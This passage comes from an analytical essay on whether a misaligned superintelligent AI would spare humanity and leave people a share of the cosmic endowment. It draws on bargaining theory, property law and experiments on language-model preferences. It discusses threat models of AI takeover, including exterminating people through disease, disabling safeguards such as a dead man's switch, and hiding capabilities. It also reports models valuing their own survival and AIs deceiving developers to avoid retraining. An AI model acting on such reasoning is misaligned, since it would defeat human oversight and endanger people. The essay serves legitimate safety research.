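The commenter also described how an AI might care slightly about humans. The AI loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, gains 10 units if it gives humans a star, and gains 1,000 if it uses the star itself. It would sacrifice the whole solar system to save eight billion people, but it would never give them another star. On the middle estimate of the endowment, a month's delay would lose it six billion stars, worth 6 trillion units, while killing everyone would lose it only 8 billion units. So it would wait at most about an hour to save humanity. If an AI puts a fixed value on each human life, a larger cosmic endowment makes people less safe, because every delay loses more stars. Christiano avoids this by measuring caring as a share of the AI's resources,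 so the amount that goes to humans grows with the total.

The writer John Clark Levin admires Greenblatt's work but expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. Across all the ways in which superintelligence might arrive, he gives a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% follows if the takeovers are the cases in which more than 1% die, and if half of people die on average in the middle group:

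(0.29 + 0.08 / 2) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

On that reading, a takeover that spares nearly everyone doesn't count as a takeover, which partly explains the difference from Greenblatt.

Most of the rest comes from what Levin expects people to do. Greenblatt's industrial expansion begins when AIs already hold practically all the power. Levin doubts that humans would let AIs reach that point without a fight. He expects that if people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately and either defeat the AI or convince it that they were a threat to eliminate. He also finds it hard to imagine an AI that cares enough to choose a gentler way of taking power but not enough to mind killing billions by accident.

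Levin also expects few outcomes between survival and extinction. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths rise steeply. An army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He compares this with airliner accidents, which mostly kill nobody or everybody on board. But people live in many countries, some of them remote, so a disaster could affect them much less evenly than a crash affects a plane's passengers.

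Greenblatt and Levin also differ on how rationally AIs would behave. Greenblatt includes irrational AIs among the reasons a small motive might fail, but he mostly imagines agents that weigh what they would gain and lose. Levin observes that when present-day AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and he expects some of this to continue. An AI in that state might kill people even if sparing them took few resources and killing them put the AI itself at great risk.

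The commenter is therefore pessimistic because they doubt that AIs would care, while Levin mostly doubts that people would still be alive, and harmless enough to spare, by the time slight caring could help them. The argument from abundance doesn't address Levin's concern, because it compares what AIs and humans would have after control is settled, and the whole endowment is at stake in a struggle for control.

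### Experiments on language models

Researchers have begun to measure how AI models weigh their own interests against those of people. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options, repeated the questions, and looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Larger models were more consistent. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z, but z to x.

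To compare different goods, they fitted a curve to each one:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the quantity of the good, such as the number of lives saved, and a and b are constants for that good. Setting two curves equal shows how much of one good the model would exchange for the other. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. More reassuringly, larger models mostly disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

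Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced some of these rankings. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. The model favoured some countries over others when it had four possible answers, but chose "No preference" for every pair when that was added as a fifth. They tested only nationality, so the finding about AIs and people might still hold with a neutral option, but the same doubt applies because it came from the same kind of forced choice.

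Other experiments have found unstable preferences. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, offered models trade-offs involving things an AI might care about, such as shutdown, deletion, oversight and free time. Only 5 of the 48 combinations showed a coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they liked with what they did when their choices brought costs and rewards. The two agreed only for some models, and better in some conditions than in others.

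Later work points towards more stable preferences, at least about the models' own experiences. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how good or bad models appear to find their experiences. Their different measures agreed more closely in larger models, and models tried to end bad experiences when they could. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean the models are conscious. *ConflictBench* (2026) comes closer to the question of sparing humans. It uses interactive stories in which an AI has to choose between human safety and its own survival. In one story, a virus urges an AI that is sacrificing itself for a city to stop and save itself, and the recorded reply is to carry on with the sacrifice.

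Even GPT-4o's apparent selfishness, taken at face value, would support Christiano. A model that would give up some of its own wellbeing for enough human wellbeing puts at least some weight on people. If it cared a million times more about itself than about them, that weight would still be more than enough to justify a month's pause.

But these models were giving up nothing real, and their answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. A superintelligence would also have options that present models don't, such as replacing people with beings it liked better. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would ask models to choose between leaving people as they are and changing them into something the model prefers, when neither option requires giving up resources. The results would bear directly on the disagreement between Christiano and Soares. But even a consistent answer would describe only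 the model that gave it, not the more capable successors that it or its developers might build.

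## How much humans could obtain by bargaining

An AI that doesn't care about people at all might still leave them something if it would have to fight to take everything. Matthew Barnett expects such AIs to settle with humans because war is wasteful. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, and even the stronger side might lose. Two rational parties should therefore usually be able to find a division that both prefer to war.

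### Barnett's case for a settlement

Barnett points out that economic models of war treat each side as pursuing only its own aims, without assuming any shared values, and still don't predict that war is normal. He therefore doubts that strange aims alone would make an AI violent. When he asks people to imagine human minds copied onto computers, or genetically engineered humans far more capable than the rest, most expect these beings to trade with ordinary humans. He thinks the same reasoning applies to AIs.

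Great power could even weaken AIs' motive to attack humans. Barnett compares AIs and humans to Jeff Bezos and a minimum-wage worker, whom Bezos has no reason to rob. AIs that were much better than people at every job could become far richer than humans by selling their work, without risking a failed coup.

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) calls the likely result peaceful disempowerment, in which humans' share of wealth and influence would shrink, perhaps to almost nothing, while their livingstandards rose. He compares humans to the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, many of whom grew richer as their class lost its dominance. Elsewhere he objects to people calling a future a catastrophe without further explanation if AIs own 99.99% of the universe and every human is many orders of magnitude richer than today.

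Lukas Finnveden replied to Barnett that factory owners and workers gained on the aristocrats by earning money, and that AIs might not be able to do the same. Anyone could copy an AI, so competition would push AIs' wages down to the cost of running them, and humans would keep most of the wealth they started with. This would be good for humans as long as AIs obeyed the law, but an AI that couldn't get rich lawfully would have more reason to break it.

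Human workers would face the same competition. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* estimates about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below what a person needs to live on within 20 years, and about a two in three chance within 100. People could still live well on income from property. But they couldn't gain much by threatening to stop work, so their bargaining power would depend on how much trouble they could cause.

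### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when both would do better by agreeing to the outcome in advance. He imagined two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to a fight.

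The same reasoning applies to humans and an AI. Let q be the probability that humans would win, and let c and k be the costs of fighting to humans and to the AI, as fractions of everything at stake. Fighting is worth q − c to humans and 1 − q − k to the AI. If humans receive a share x, both sides prefer the deal when

q − c < x < q + k

This is the bargaining range. Its width is c + k, so some deal beats fighting for both sides whenever fighting costs anything.

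The range doesn't determine which deal the two sides make. If one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can keep almost the whole benefit of avoiding war. With q near zero, an AI making such an offer would have to give humans only slightly more than they could expect from fighting and losing. That might be bare survival. Humans could therefore get at most q + k, the upper end of the range, but they shouldn't expect to get that much.

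Satiable interests don't help humans bargain. Someone who would be content with a billionth of the cosmic endowment has little reason to risk death for the rest, and an AI that knew this could offer less. The most that humans could obtain doesn't change, because it depends on what the AI would lose without a deal, not on what humans want.

### How much trouble could humans cause?

*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes a hypothetical AI that could almost certainly take over but would rather not risk failure. The AI asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves humans 0.1%. The AI would accept that split if humans had a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. It would also accept if humans had no chance but it would lose 0.1% of everything by fighting them, for instance because a rival AI might exploit the war.

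The limit is much lower if a war would only delay the AI. A patient AI loses a fraction of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies by waiting a month, so it would give up no more than that to avoid a month of fighting. The table assumes that q is zero and uses the middle estimate of 4 × 10²⁰ stars.

| What fighting would cost the AI | Largest share humans could get | Stars in that share | Stars per person |
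|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of everything | 10⁻³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 50 million |
| One year's delay | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 70 billion | 9 |
| One month's delay | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 billion | 3/4 |
| One day's delay | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 200 million | 1/40 |

Even a very destructive war might fall in the lower rows. If the AI's industry doubled every month, destroying half of it would set the AI back one month, and destroying 99.9% would set it back about ten months. To get 0.1% of everything, humans would need some chance of stopping the AI for good, or of letting a rival do so.

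The critic who replied to Barnett in 2025 doubted that humans could do enough damage to obtain much by bargaining. Humans can demand no more than the AI would lose by exterminating them, and the critic thought that an AI could do this with fairly little loss by spreading diseases, poisoning water or destroying food supplies. People could threaten to wreck the resources the AI wanted, but the critic thought that even all the world's nuclear weapons might not destroy enough of those resources once the AI ran in too many places to switch off. The critic accepted that a settlement was likely but concluded that it could leave people worse off than they are now.

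### What abundance adds to the bargain

With a larger cosmic endowment, each of these shares would contain more stars but remain the same fraction of the total. If ten times as many galaxies were within reach, the AI would still lose the same fraction of them from a month's delay, and humans could ask for up to 60 billion stars instead of six billion.

Even this holds only if the AI's losses grow with the total resources at stake, as losses from delay or a risk of defeat do. Suppose humans could destroy one star's worth of machinery and do no other harm. The AI would give up at most one star to prevent that, however many galaxies it expected to own. As Fearon notes, the costs in his model are relative to what each side could gain by winning, so the same damage matters less when the prize is bigger.

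Abundance also does little for people while most of the usable resources are on Earth, because a tiny fraction of Earth's resources would not keep people alive. An AI facing a month of war might promise them six billion distant stars and still refuse to leave Earth intact. Sparing the planet could delay it by more than three months even if its industry doubled every month, so fighting would delay it less. It might agree to put people in sealed shelters instead. If it would lose 0.1% of everything by fighting, it would accept a delay of up to 5.5 million years to avoid war, so it could easily spare the planet.

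Impatience doesn't change this comparison much, because an AI with a high discount rate loses more both from a month of war and from the three months it takes to spare Earth.

### Why rational parties might fight anyway

Fearon identifies three reasons rational parties may fight even though a deal would be better for both: private information, goods that can't be divided, and the inability to commit to a deal.

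Private information matters because each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both parties in the $100 example felt certain of winning, each would demand at least $80. They could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a plan of attack can ruin the plan. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan struck at once. Japan couldn't explain the basis for this estimate without giving up its advantage.

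An AI that had found a way to escape human control would face the same difficulty, because describing the method would help people block it. If people thought they had a 30% chance of winning a war and expected to lose 10% of all resources by fighting, they would demand at least 20%. An AI that knew their real chance was 0.1%, and expected to lose 0.1% of all resources by fighting, would offer at most 0.2%.

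The critic thought that an AI could solve this by demonstrating what it could do, unless a convincing demonstration would cause serious harm or the AI would gain more from surprise. *Will AI and humanity go to war* is more pessimistic, partly because AIs' abilities are hard to measure and their workings are hard to interpret. When a commenter suggested that mistaken confidence could cause a war, Barnett agreed but didn't think war was the most likely outcome. The critic also doubted that humanity would act as a single rational party. Even if most governments accepted a settlement, a government that rejected it might start a war.

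Goods that can't be divided seem less of a problem. Fearon argues that parties can usually pay each other, link several issues or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. The critic expected humans and AIs to be flexible enough to avoid this problem. Earth is a harder case, because many people would refuse to trade it for anything.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that two sides fighting over an indivisible prize could avoid the damage of war by holding a lottery with the same odds as the war. But if humans had almost no chance of winning a war, a lottery for Earth would give them almost no chance of keeping it. Each side would also need to trust the other to accept a loss, so Powell treats indivisible goods as another commitment problem.

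Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot.

Suppose humans would have a 40% chance of winning if they struck first and 5% if the AI did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of all resources by fighting. Humans would attack unless a deal gave them at least 30%, while the AI would attack unless the deal gave humans 15% or less. No division would prevent war, even though both sides would prefer many divisions to war if someone could enforce them.

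### When power shifts quickly

Powell traces both preventive war and the rush to strike first to a large, rapid shift in power. He shows that such a shift can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose humans now have an 80% chance of defeating an AI but will soon have no chance, and a war at any time would destroy 10% of all resources. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the total. If they wait, the AI will be able to win a war and keep the 90% that survives, so it will have no reason to leave them more than 10%. The AI could promise today to leave them 75%, but both sides know it would gain by breaking that promise later, so humans fight now.

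More generally, let g be the rise in the AI's chance of winning and f the fraction that a war destroys. If both sides are patient, the weakening side prefers to fight at once when

g(1 − f) > f

In the example, 0.72 is greater than 0.1. Humans would hold back only if a war would destroy more than about 44% of everything.

The speed of the shift matters because a slower shift gives the AI longer to compensate humans while they are still strong. At best, it could let them have everything until it overtook them, and 10% afterwards. If humans discounted the future at 5% a year and lost their advantage within one year, this offer would be worth about 14% of the total to them, much less than the 72% they could expect from fighting. If their advantage faded gradually over 30 years, the same offer would be worth about 80% and peace would be possible, but an AI whose industry doubled every month would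 overtake them sooner than that.

Abundance does help, in a way that Powell's model leaves out. In the model, the value of resources is proportional to their amount, so 72% is far better than 10%. People with satiable interests might be almost as happy with 10%, or even with a few stars each, as with everything, so they would have little reason to accept a 20% chance of defeat to get more. Fearon argues that declining states start preventive wars because they fear the peace they will later have to accept, and great wealth could make that peace tolerable.

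But it would be tolerable only if the AI kept leaving humans something. A month's delay is a serious loss to the AI only before it has launched its probes. Once the probes are on their way to other galaxies, a war on Earth may not delay them at all. Humans would then lose their bargaining power just when the AI was supposed to start handing over stars.

### Deals made while humans are strong

People could try to settle the division early, while they can still switch AIs off. An AI might readily promise them 0.1% of everything at that stage. But if it could later defeat them in a conflict that delayed it by a month, it would lose nearly 70 million times as much by keeping the promise as by breaking it.

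An early deal therefore has to change what each side will be able to do later. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or handing some of it over. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make similar gains. An AI could likewise agree to grow slowly or let humans control part of its power supply.

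The critic suggested a dead man's switch that would destroy resources if the AI attacked. That would give the AI more to lose by attacking, but it would also put it in permanent danger. Powell describes a separate cause of war that applies here, in which a state may attack because deterring its enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it once. If the switch had even a one-in-a-million chance of going off by accident and ruining everything, the AI would expect to lose over 60,000 times as much from that risk as from a month's delay, so it would have a strong motive to disable the switch.

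Humans also have a commitment problem, because a weak AI that revealed its real aims in order to bargain would give its developers the information they needed to retrain or delete it. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024) proposes legal freedoms that would let AIs pursue their aims openly and give them less reason to deceive people. That could make early bargaining safer for AIs, but humans would still need institutions that could enforce the deal against a much stronger AI.

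*Freeing Thucydides* expresses hope that small agreements could grow into a permanent settlement, since everyone would prefer one to an endless contest. But it warns that promises to a party that has disarmed aren't credible, and that one side might gain a decisive advantage before the others had worked out how to verify a deal. Repeated small trades could build trust in the meantime, because a side that cheated would lose future trades. This incentive disappears once a single betrayal can eliminate the other party for good, as with Fearon's gunslingers, because the betrayer has no future dealings with it to lose.

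## Whether a small share can be secure without matching power

The fifth premise is that humans will keep what AIs grant them. Humans with a billionth of the cosmic endowment would be rich but could not defend their property by force. They might still keep it because it isn't worth taking, because AIs need property rules among themselves, because AIs want others to trust their promises, or because someone has built in a guarantee that nobody can undo.

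### A holding too small to be worth taking

On the middle estimate, a billionth of the endowment is 400 billion stars. If humans held that share and a thousand AIs divided the rest equally, an AI that seized every human star would increase its holdings by only a millionth. Even a small risk of trouble could outweigh that gain.

But AIs may not be equally rich. One that owned a billionth of the endowment could double its wealth by robbing humans, and one that owned a single star could gain 400 billion more stars. Humans' safety therefore depends on the poorest AI that is strong enough to rob them. Richer AIs would have little reason to stop it, because humans' share would be too small for them to bother taking or defending. An AI that cares about humans just enough to give them a billionth of its resources would stop defending them once that took more than a billionth.

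In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models a world where each party can take everything from anyone weaker, and taking uses up no resources. People are ranked by strength from 0 to 1, one AI has a strength above 1, and the weak can't join forces. The AI ends up with everything if it always wants more. If it is satisfied before then, it leaves the rest to others. An AI with linear values, which values each additional unit of resources as much as the last, is never satisfied, so in this model it would not leave humans even a billionth of the resources.

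Gans then supposes that the AI has to spend resources to become stronger. Let f(s) be what people of strength s own, and c′(s) the extra cost of becoming strong enough to rob them. The AI takes everything if, at every level of strength,

f(s) > c′(s)

The AI starts with the weakest people and uses what it takes from them to become strong enough to rob others. Once it can rob someone strong, it can rob everyone weaker without needing more strength, so owning little doesn't protect the weak. Owners who are rich but weak are the most useful to it, because it can take the most from them with the least strength.

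Gans also describes an AI that would choose not to become stronger. If it could gain power only by building a second AI that specialized in gaining power, the second AI could take everything from the first. The first would therefore refuse to build it and would obtain resources only through trade. This reason for restraint disappears if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original aims, and Gans leaves open whether it could. The restraint also doesn't help humans if an AI is already stronger than they are.

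### Rules that AIs need among themselves

AIs that own property have to protect it from one another. If they use the same law for humans, robbing humans would weaken a rule that every AI relies on. Robin Hanson made this case in a 2009 blog post, after a workshop where most of the experts thought it very important to give future robots the right values.

Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would look for a place where others valued their skills, goods were cheap and the law kept predators in check, and few would study surveys of its people's values. Retirees would care less about the demand for their skills, and Hanson thinks humans will be like retirees once robots are vastly more capable than people. If the robots' own law protected human property, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a world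 they no longer understood.

In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include members of both groups. Otherwise, AIs might deny humans the law's protection without alarming one another. If AIs let the strongest of them rob the weakest, the next weakest would have reason to worry, but letting AIs rob only humans wouldn't make any AI the next target. The law protects humans best when AIs can't easily separate human property from their own, for instance because both own shares in the same companies.

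Even a law that treats everyone equally could ruin humans. If AIs agreed that any star left unused for a thousand years would return to a common pool, AIs that used all their stars would lose nothing, but most people would lose stars because they could never use fifty each. AIs could also tax idle property or enforce contracts that no human fully understood. Hanson acknowledges a version of this problem when he notes that large numbers of immigrants in a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper.

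In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans should give AIs legal rights so that both sides gain more from trade than from war. They propose that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They start with a game in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000.

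A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as an AI's promise to design a vaccine in return for computer time. In the model, each contract is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading unless one attacks. After 1,667 contracts, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

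Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that it would generally just require more rounds. But if each round counts for a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / d

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. At a discount rate of 5% a year, daily trades would be worth about 22,000, but monthly trades only about 720, however long they continued. The attacker's prize is also fixed in the model, whereas an AI that defeated humans could then build an economy across the galaxies without human involvement.

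Trade would last only as long as humans had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that whether they do depends on which resource AIs are short of. If AIs lacked chips but had spare energy, they might pay people to look after their computers, since people don't need chips to live. If they lacked energy, they would gain more by cutting off people's supply. An AI powerful enough to win a conflict with almost no losses, and to do every task itself, would have no reason to trade.

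Salib and Goldstein also want to deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely, since a sudden jump in power could undermine the incentives for peace. The argument from abundance assumes that AIs have spread across the galaxies, which they could hardly do under those limits. It also assumes that humans live off what they own instead of working. Salib and Goldstein's model is therefore better evidence about the first years of living with capable AIs than about whether humans could keep a billionth of the endowment afterwards.

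### A reputation for keeping promises

An AI might also leave humans alone to show other AIs that it keeps its word, even if it cared very little about its reputation. Suppose dealings with other AIs provide 1% of everything an AI wants. Seizing a billionth of the endowment from humans would then lose the AI more than it gained if the resulting distrust reduced the value of those dealings by more than one part in ten million.

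An AI that robbed humans might not lose the trust of other AIs. They might learn only that it cheats those who can't retaliate, and none of them would be as weak as humans. They would worry more if they expected to become weak later, or if they couldn't tell whether it would cheat only humans. A lone AI would have no other AIs' trust to lose, and one that had never promised humans anything could rob them without breaking its word.

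Reputation also depends on others finding out what someone has done. Salib and Goldstein discuss the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's argument that neighbours in small, close-knit communities can settle disputes through informal norms and reputation, with little need for law. Formal rules become more important when strangers trade in complicated ways. AIs in different galaxies would be farther apart than any strangers on Earth. News of a theft in the Milky Way would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and the thief could send its own account at the same speed.

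### Guarantees that nobody can undo

Developers might avoid these calculations by building AIs that could never want to take human property. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect wealthy people to invest in "commitment technology" that stops their heirs from spending the family fortune. Family trusts already do this to some extent, and AIs may be much easier than people to bind to a policy. The same methods could bind AIs to protect human holdings, and every new AI could inherit the obligation.

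Such a guarantee would have to cover every AI strong enough to rob humans, including those that other AIs build later. An AI might fail to pass the obligation on to its successors, because it would face the same problem controlling them that humans face controlling it. If developers could reliably make AIs protect human property forever, they could probably also make AIs care about people. The guarantee therefore requires much of the success in shaping AIs' aims that abundance was supposed to make unnecessary.

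A permanent guarantee also makes any mistake in it permanent. If it defined "human" by biology, descendants who became digital minds could lose everything. If it defined the word loosely, AIs might qualify by making a few changes to themselves. AIs could also use commitment technology to bind one another to an agreement that left humans with nothing.

Distance could eventually guarantee the security of humans with a small share. Once the expansion of space has put clusters of galaxies beyond one another's reach, humans who had a cluster to themselves would be safe from AIs everywhere else. But the Local Group won't be isolated in this way for about 150 billion years, and humans would have to survive without this protection until then. They would also need a cluster that contained no disloyal AIs.

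### Owners who contribute nothing

Trammell and Patel's essay was about inequality between humans, but it started an argument about whether humans would own anything at all. At present, extra machines become less useful when there aren't enough workers to operate them, which limits how much richer than everyone else the owners of capital can become. If robots could do all the work, extra machines would stay useful and nearly all income would go to their owners. Unless governments redistributed wealth, the families that started out richest and saved most would own almost everything, as in Laine's frozen society.

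Critics objected that this assumes the surviving owners will be human. Yudkowsky compared the assumption to writing a claim of ownership in crayon on a card and waving it at the sea. The objection weakens the essay more as a forecast than as an argument about inequality, because Trammell and Patel set out to explore what follows if AI makes capital the source of nearly all growth. They also warn against assuming that democracy would survive full automation by default.

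Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), gave a more detailed objection in a comment on the essay. The paper describes how humans could lose influence step by step, without a coup. Governments now need people to think for them, serve in their armies and police, and not revolt, and elections add a formal check. Kulveit expects human influence through all these channels to decline at about the same time as the value of human work. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that society has less incentive to care about people when it no longer needs their labour.

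Kulveit also expects AIs to end up owning nearly all capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of property that AIs will understand sooner than humans do. Suppose humans start out owning everything, and each time the economy doubles, half of the growth on their property goes to AIs. Humans' wealth grows by half while the total doubles, so after 30 doublings their share is

0.75³⁰ ≈ 0.02%

In absolute terms, their holding is about 190,000 times what it was at the start. This outcome is harmless according to the argument from abundance, but by Kulveit's first point it might not last, because humans would by then have little say over the governments and courts that decide whether they keep the 0.02%.

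Trammell and Patel reply to such fears that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. They suggest that a society could deliberately keep some of this destructive power widely distributed, much as people go to the gym now that their jobs no longer keep them fit. For example, they mention that ordinary people might be able to threaten others with engineered viruses.

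Kulveit answers that a virus mostly endangers other people. A state has less to fear from disease as it relies more on machines. And if the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to remove it, perhaps by keeping a smaller population as brains in vats, which would be easier to protect.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, distinguish owning machines from controlling them, and rank ways of sharing wealth by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives little, since people only receive cash from the state. Shares in companies give more, because the owners can vote and receive dividends wherever a company moves. The most extreme option would give each person a device that could shut down or destroy particular machines, so that owners could stop production as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho stress that such devices could be extremely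 dangerous if implemented badly.

Trammell and Ho also give evidence against the view that unproductive people must lose everything. Developed countries make large payments to the elderly and disabled, and taxpayers support a system that punishes anyone who refuses to contribute. A similar arrangement could in principle continue indefinitely. But elderly people can vote, most of them once worked, and younger taxpayers expect to grow old themselves, whereas AIs would not expect to become human. Trammell and Ho add that if the wealthy supported everyone else only through an understanding among themselves, a shock or a renegotiation could end that support.

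### How long the holding has to last

A holding can be safe in any given year and still be almost certain to disappear eventually. If the yearly risk of losing it is a constant p, the chance that it lasts t years is

(1 − p)ᵗ ≈ e^(−pt)

and its half-life, the time by which the chance of having lost it reaches 50%, is about 0.69 / p. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, that is about 700 years.

| Constant yearly risk of loss | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting ten billion years |
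|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One in a million (10⁻⁶) | 690,000 years | 99.9% | 37% | Practically zero |
| One in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰) | 6.9 billion years | Over 99.9999% | 99.99% | 37% |

A share of resources with a 10⁻¹⁰ risk of being lost each year has a 37% chance of lasting ten billion years. A 90% chance requires a yearly risk of about 10⁻¹¹. Nobody could establish from experience that a political arrangement was this safe.

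How much this matters depends on the discount rate. For someone who discounts the future at 1% a year, a constant 0.1% annual risk of losing an endless income lowers its value by only about 9%. The loss is far greater for someone who doesn't discount at all, because the income would last 1,000 years on average when it could have lasted billions.

The answer changes if the risk falls over time, because the chance of lasting forever depends on the sum of all the yearly risks. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century. The yearly risks then add up to about 0.14, however long the future is, and the chance of never losing the holding is

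e^(−0.14) ≈ 87%

If the risk halves only once every 1,000 years, the chance of keeping the holding indefinitely is about 24%. The risk has to keep falling, though. If it stopped at one in a million a year, the holding would have a half-life of about 700,000 years.

The risk that AIs take humans' small share could well fall over time. It may be highest while AIs are competing for resources and each new generation is stronger than the last. Once technology reached its limits and every galaxy had an owner, power would shift less and AIs would have fewer occasions to change the rules. But the risk could rise again much later, as the stars burned out and stored energy became scarce. AIs that had ignored a billionth of the total when energy was plentiful might then begin to want it.

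If the yearly risk that a guarantee fails is unknown, treating it as constant at a best guess can greatly understate the chance that the guarantee lasts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a guarantee is perfect and a 90% chance that it fails at 0.1% a year. The chance that it lasts ten billion years is then about 10%, whereas a constant risk at the average of 0.09% a year would make it practically zero. If the guarantee had already lasted 5,000 years, people could be about 94% confident that it was perfect, since one with a 0.1% yearly risk would probably have failed by then.

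### Whether a larger share would be safer

If AIs could change the law or break their promises at will, humans' share would be no safer at half of the endowment than at a billionth. In the simplest version of Gans's model, the strongest party takes everything, even from a rival almost as strong, so a larger share would protect humans only if it made them the strongest.

A larger human share could even be less secure. An AI that gets 1% of what it wants from dealings with others has good reason not to risk them by seizing a human share of a billionth of the endowment. If humans held half, the AI would gain far more by seizing it than it would lose, even if every other AI then refused to deal with it. A share that is safe because it isn't worth taking also loses that protection as it grows.

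A billionth of the stars already gives humans plenty of room to spread out, since it includes enough for 400 billion settlements. If each of a million settlements faced an independent 0.1% risk of destruction each year, about 45 would still exist after 10,000 years, and the survivors could found new ones in the meantime. Spreading out can't protect settlements from a risk they all share, such as AIs everywhere ceasing to recognize human property.

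Humans could also spend their wealth on defence, but they would need AI guards because people alone couldn't fight AIs. Guards strong enough to protect them could also rob them. The same control problem stops the AI in Gans's model from building a stronger AI. More resources would buy more protection if people could trust their guards, but otherwise a larger army might only make a betrayal more dangerous.

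Loyal guards and a say over the rules are different kinds of power from owning more stars. Trammell and Ho mention companies in which minority shareholders could veto certain changes. Humans could ask for a similar veto over changes to the laws that protect Earth and their holdings. The veto would restrict AIs very little, since they could still do as they liked with everything else, and it would prevent them from lawfully voting the humans' share away. But it wouldn't stop AIs that were willing to break the law, so humans would also need some AIs with the strength and motive to enforce the veto.

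## How weak holders have fared beside strong neighbours

History offers a rough check on these theories of security. Many peoples and states have lived beside neighbours who could have taken everything they had. Some kept their property for centuries, and others lost nearly all of it.

### Indigenous land in the United States

Farrell, Burow and colleagues, in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021), measured one of the largest losses. They used treaties, court records, government reports and tribes' own archives to work out where each tribe lived in what is now the contiguous United States. They then compared each tribe's earliest documented location, often the land it held before its last forced move in the nineteenth century, with the land that the census now records as tribal.

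Tribes once occupied about 7 million square kilometres and today have recognized land in about 427,000, a fall of 93.9%. About 42% of the tribes have no recognized land at all. The others have an average of 2.6% of their former area.

The method may overstate the fall, because the historical figures count a whole county if a tribe had territory in any part of it, while the modern ones follow exact boundaries. Gaps in the old records have the opposite effect, since they leave out land and sometimes entire tribes. Neither problem is large enough to change the overall finding.

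Governments tended to move tribes to land that seemed less valuable at the time. Farrell and colleagues found that present tribal lands get about 23% less rain than the historical ones and are 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas. But the present lands are also lower and less rugged, which can make farming easier.

The Black Hills of South Dakota show what could happen when land that tribes still held turned out to be valuable. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in 1980, a treaty of 1868 reserved the hills for the Sioux and required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any later sale. In 1874 an army expedition confirmed that the hills contained gold. The army turned prospectors away for about a year, sometimes by force. The government then offered $6 million for the hills, but Sioux leaders knew about the gold and wanted at least $70 million. In November 1875 President Grant secretly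 decided that the army should stop keeping miners out, because he believed resisting the miners only made them keener.

War followed in 1876. The army took the weapons and horses of the Sioux who surrendered, and Congress refused to keep feeding them unless they gave up the hills. Only about 10% of the men signed the new agreement, but Congress enacted it anyway in 1877. The Sioux could not challenge this in court until 1920.

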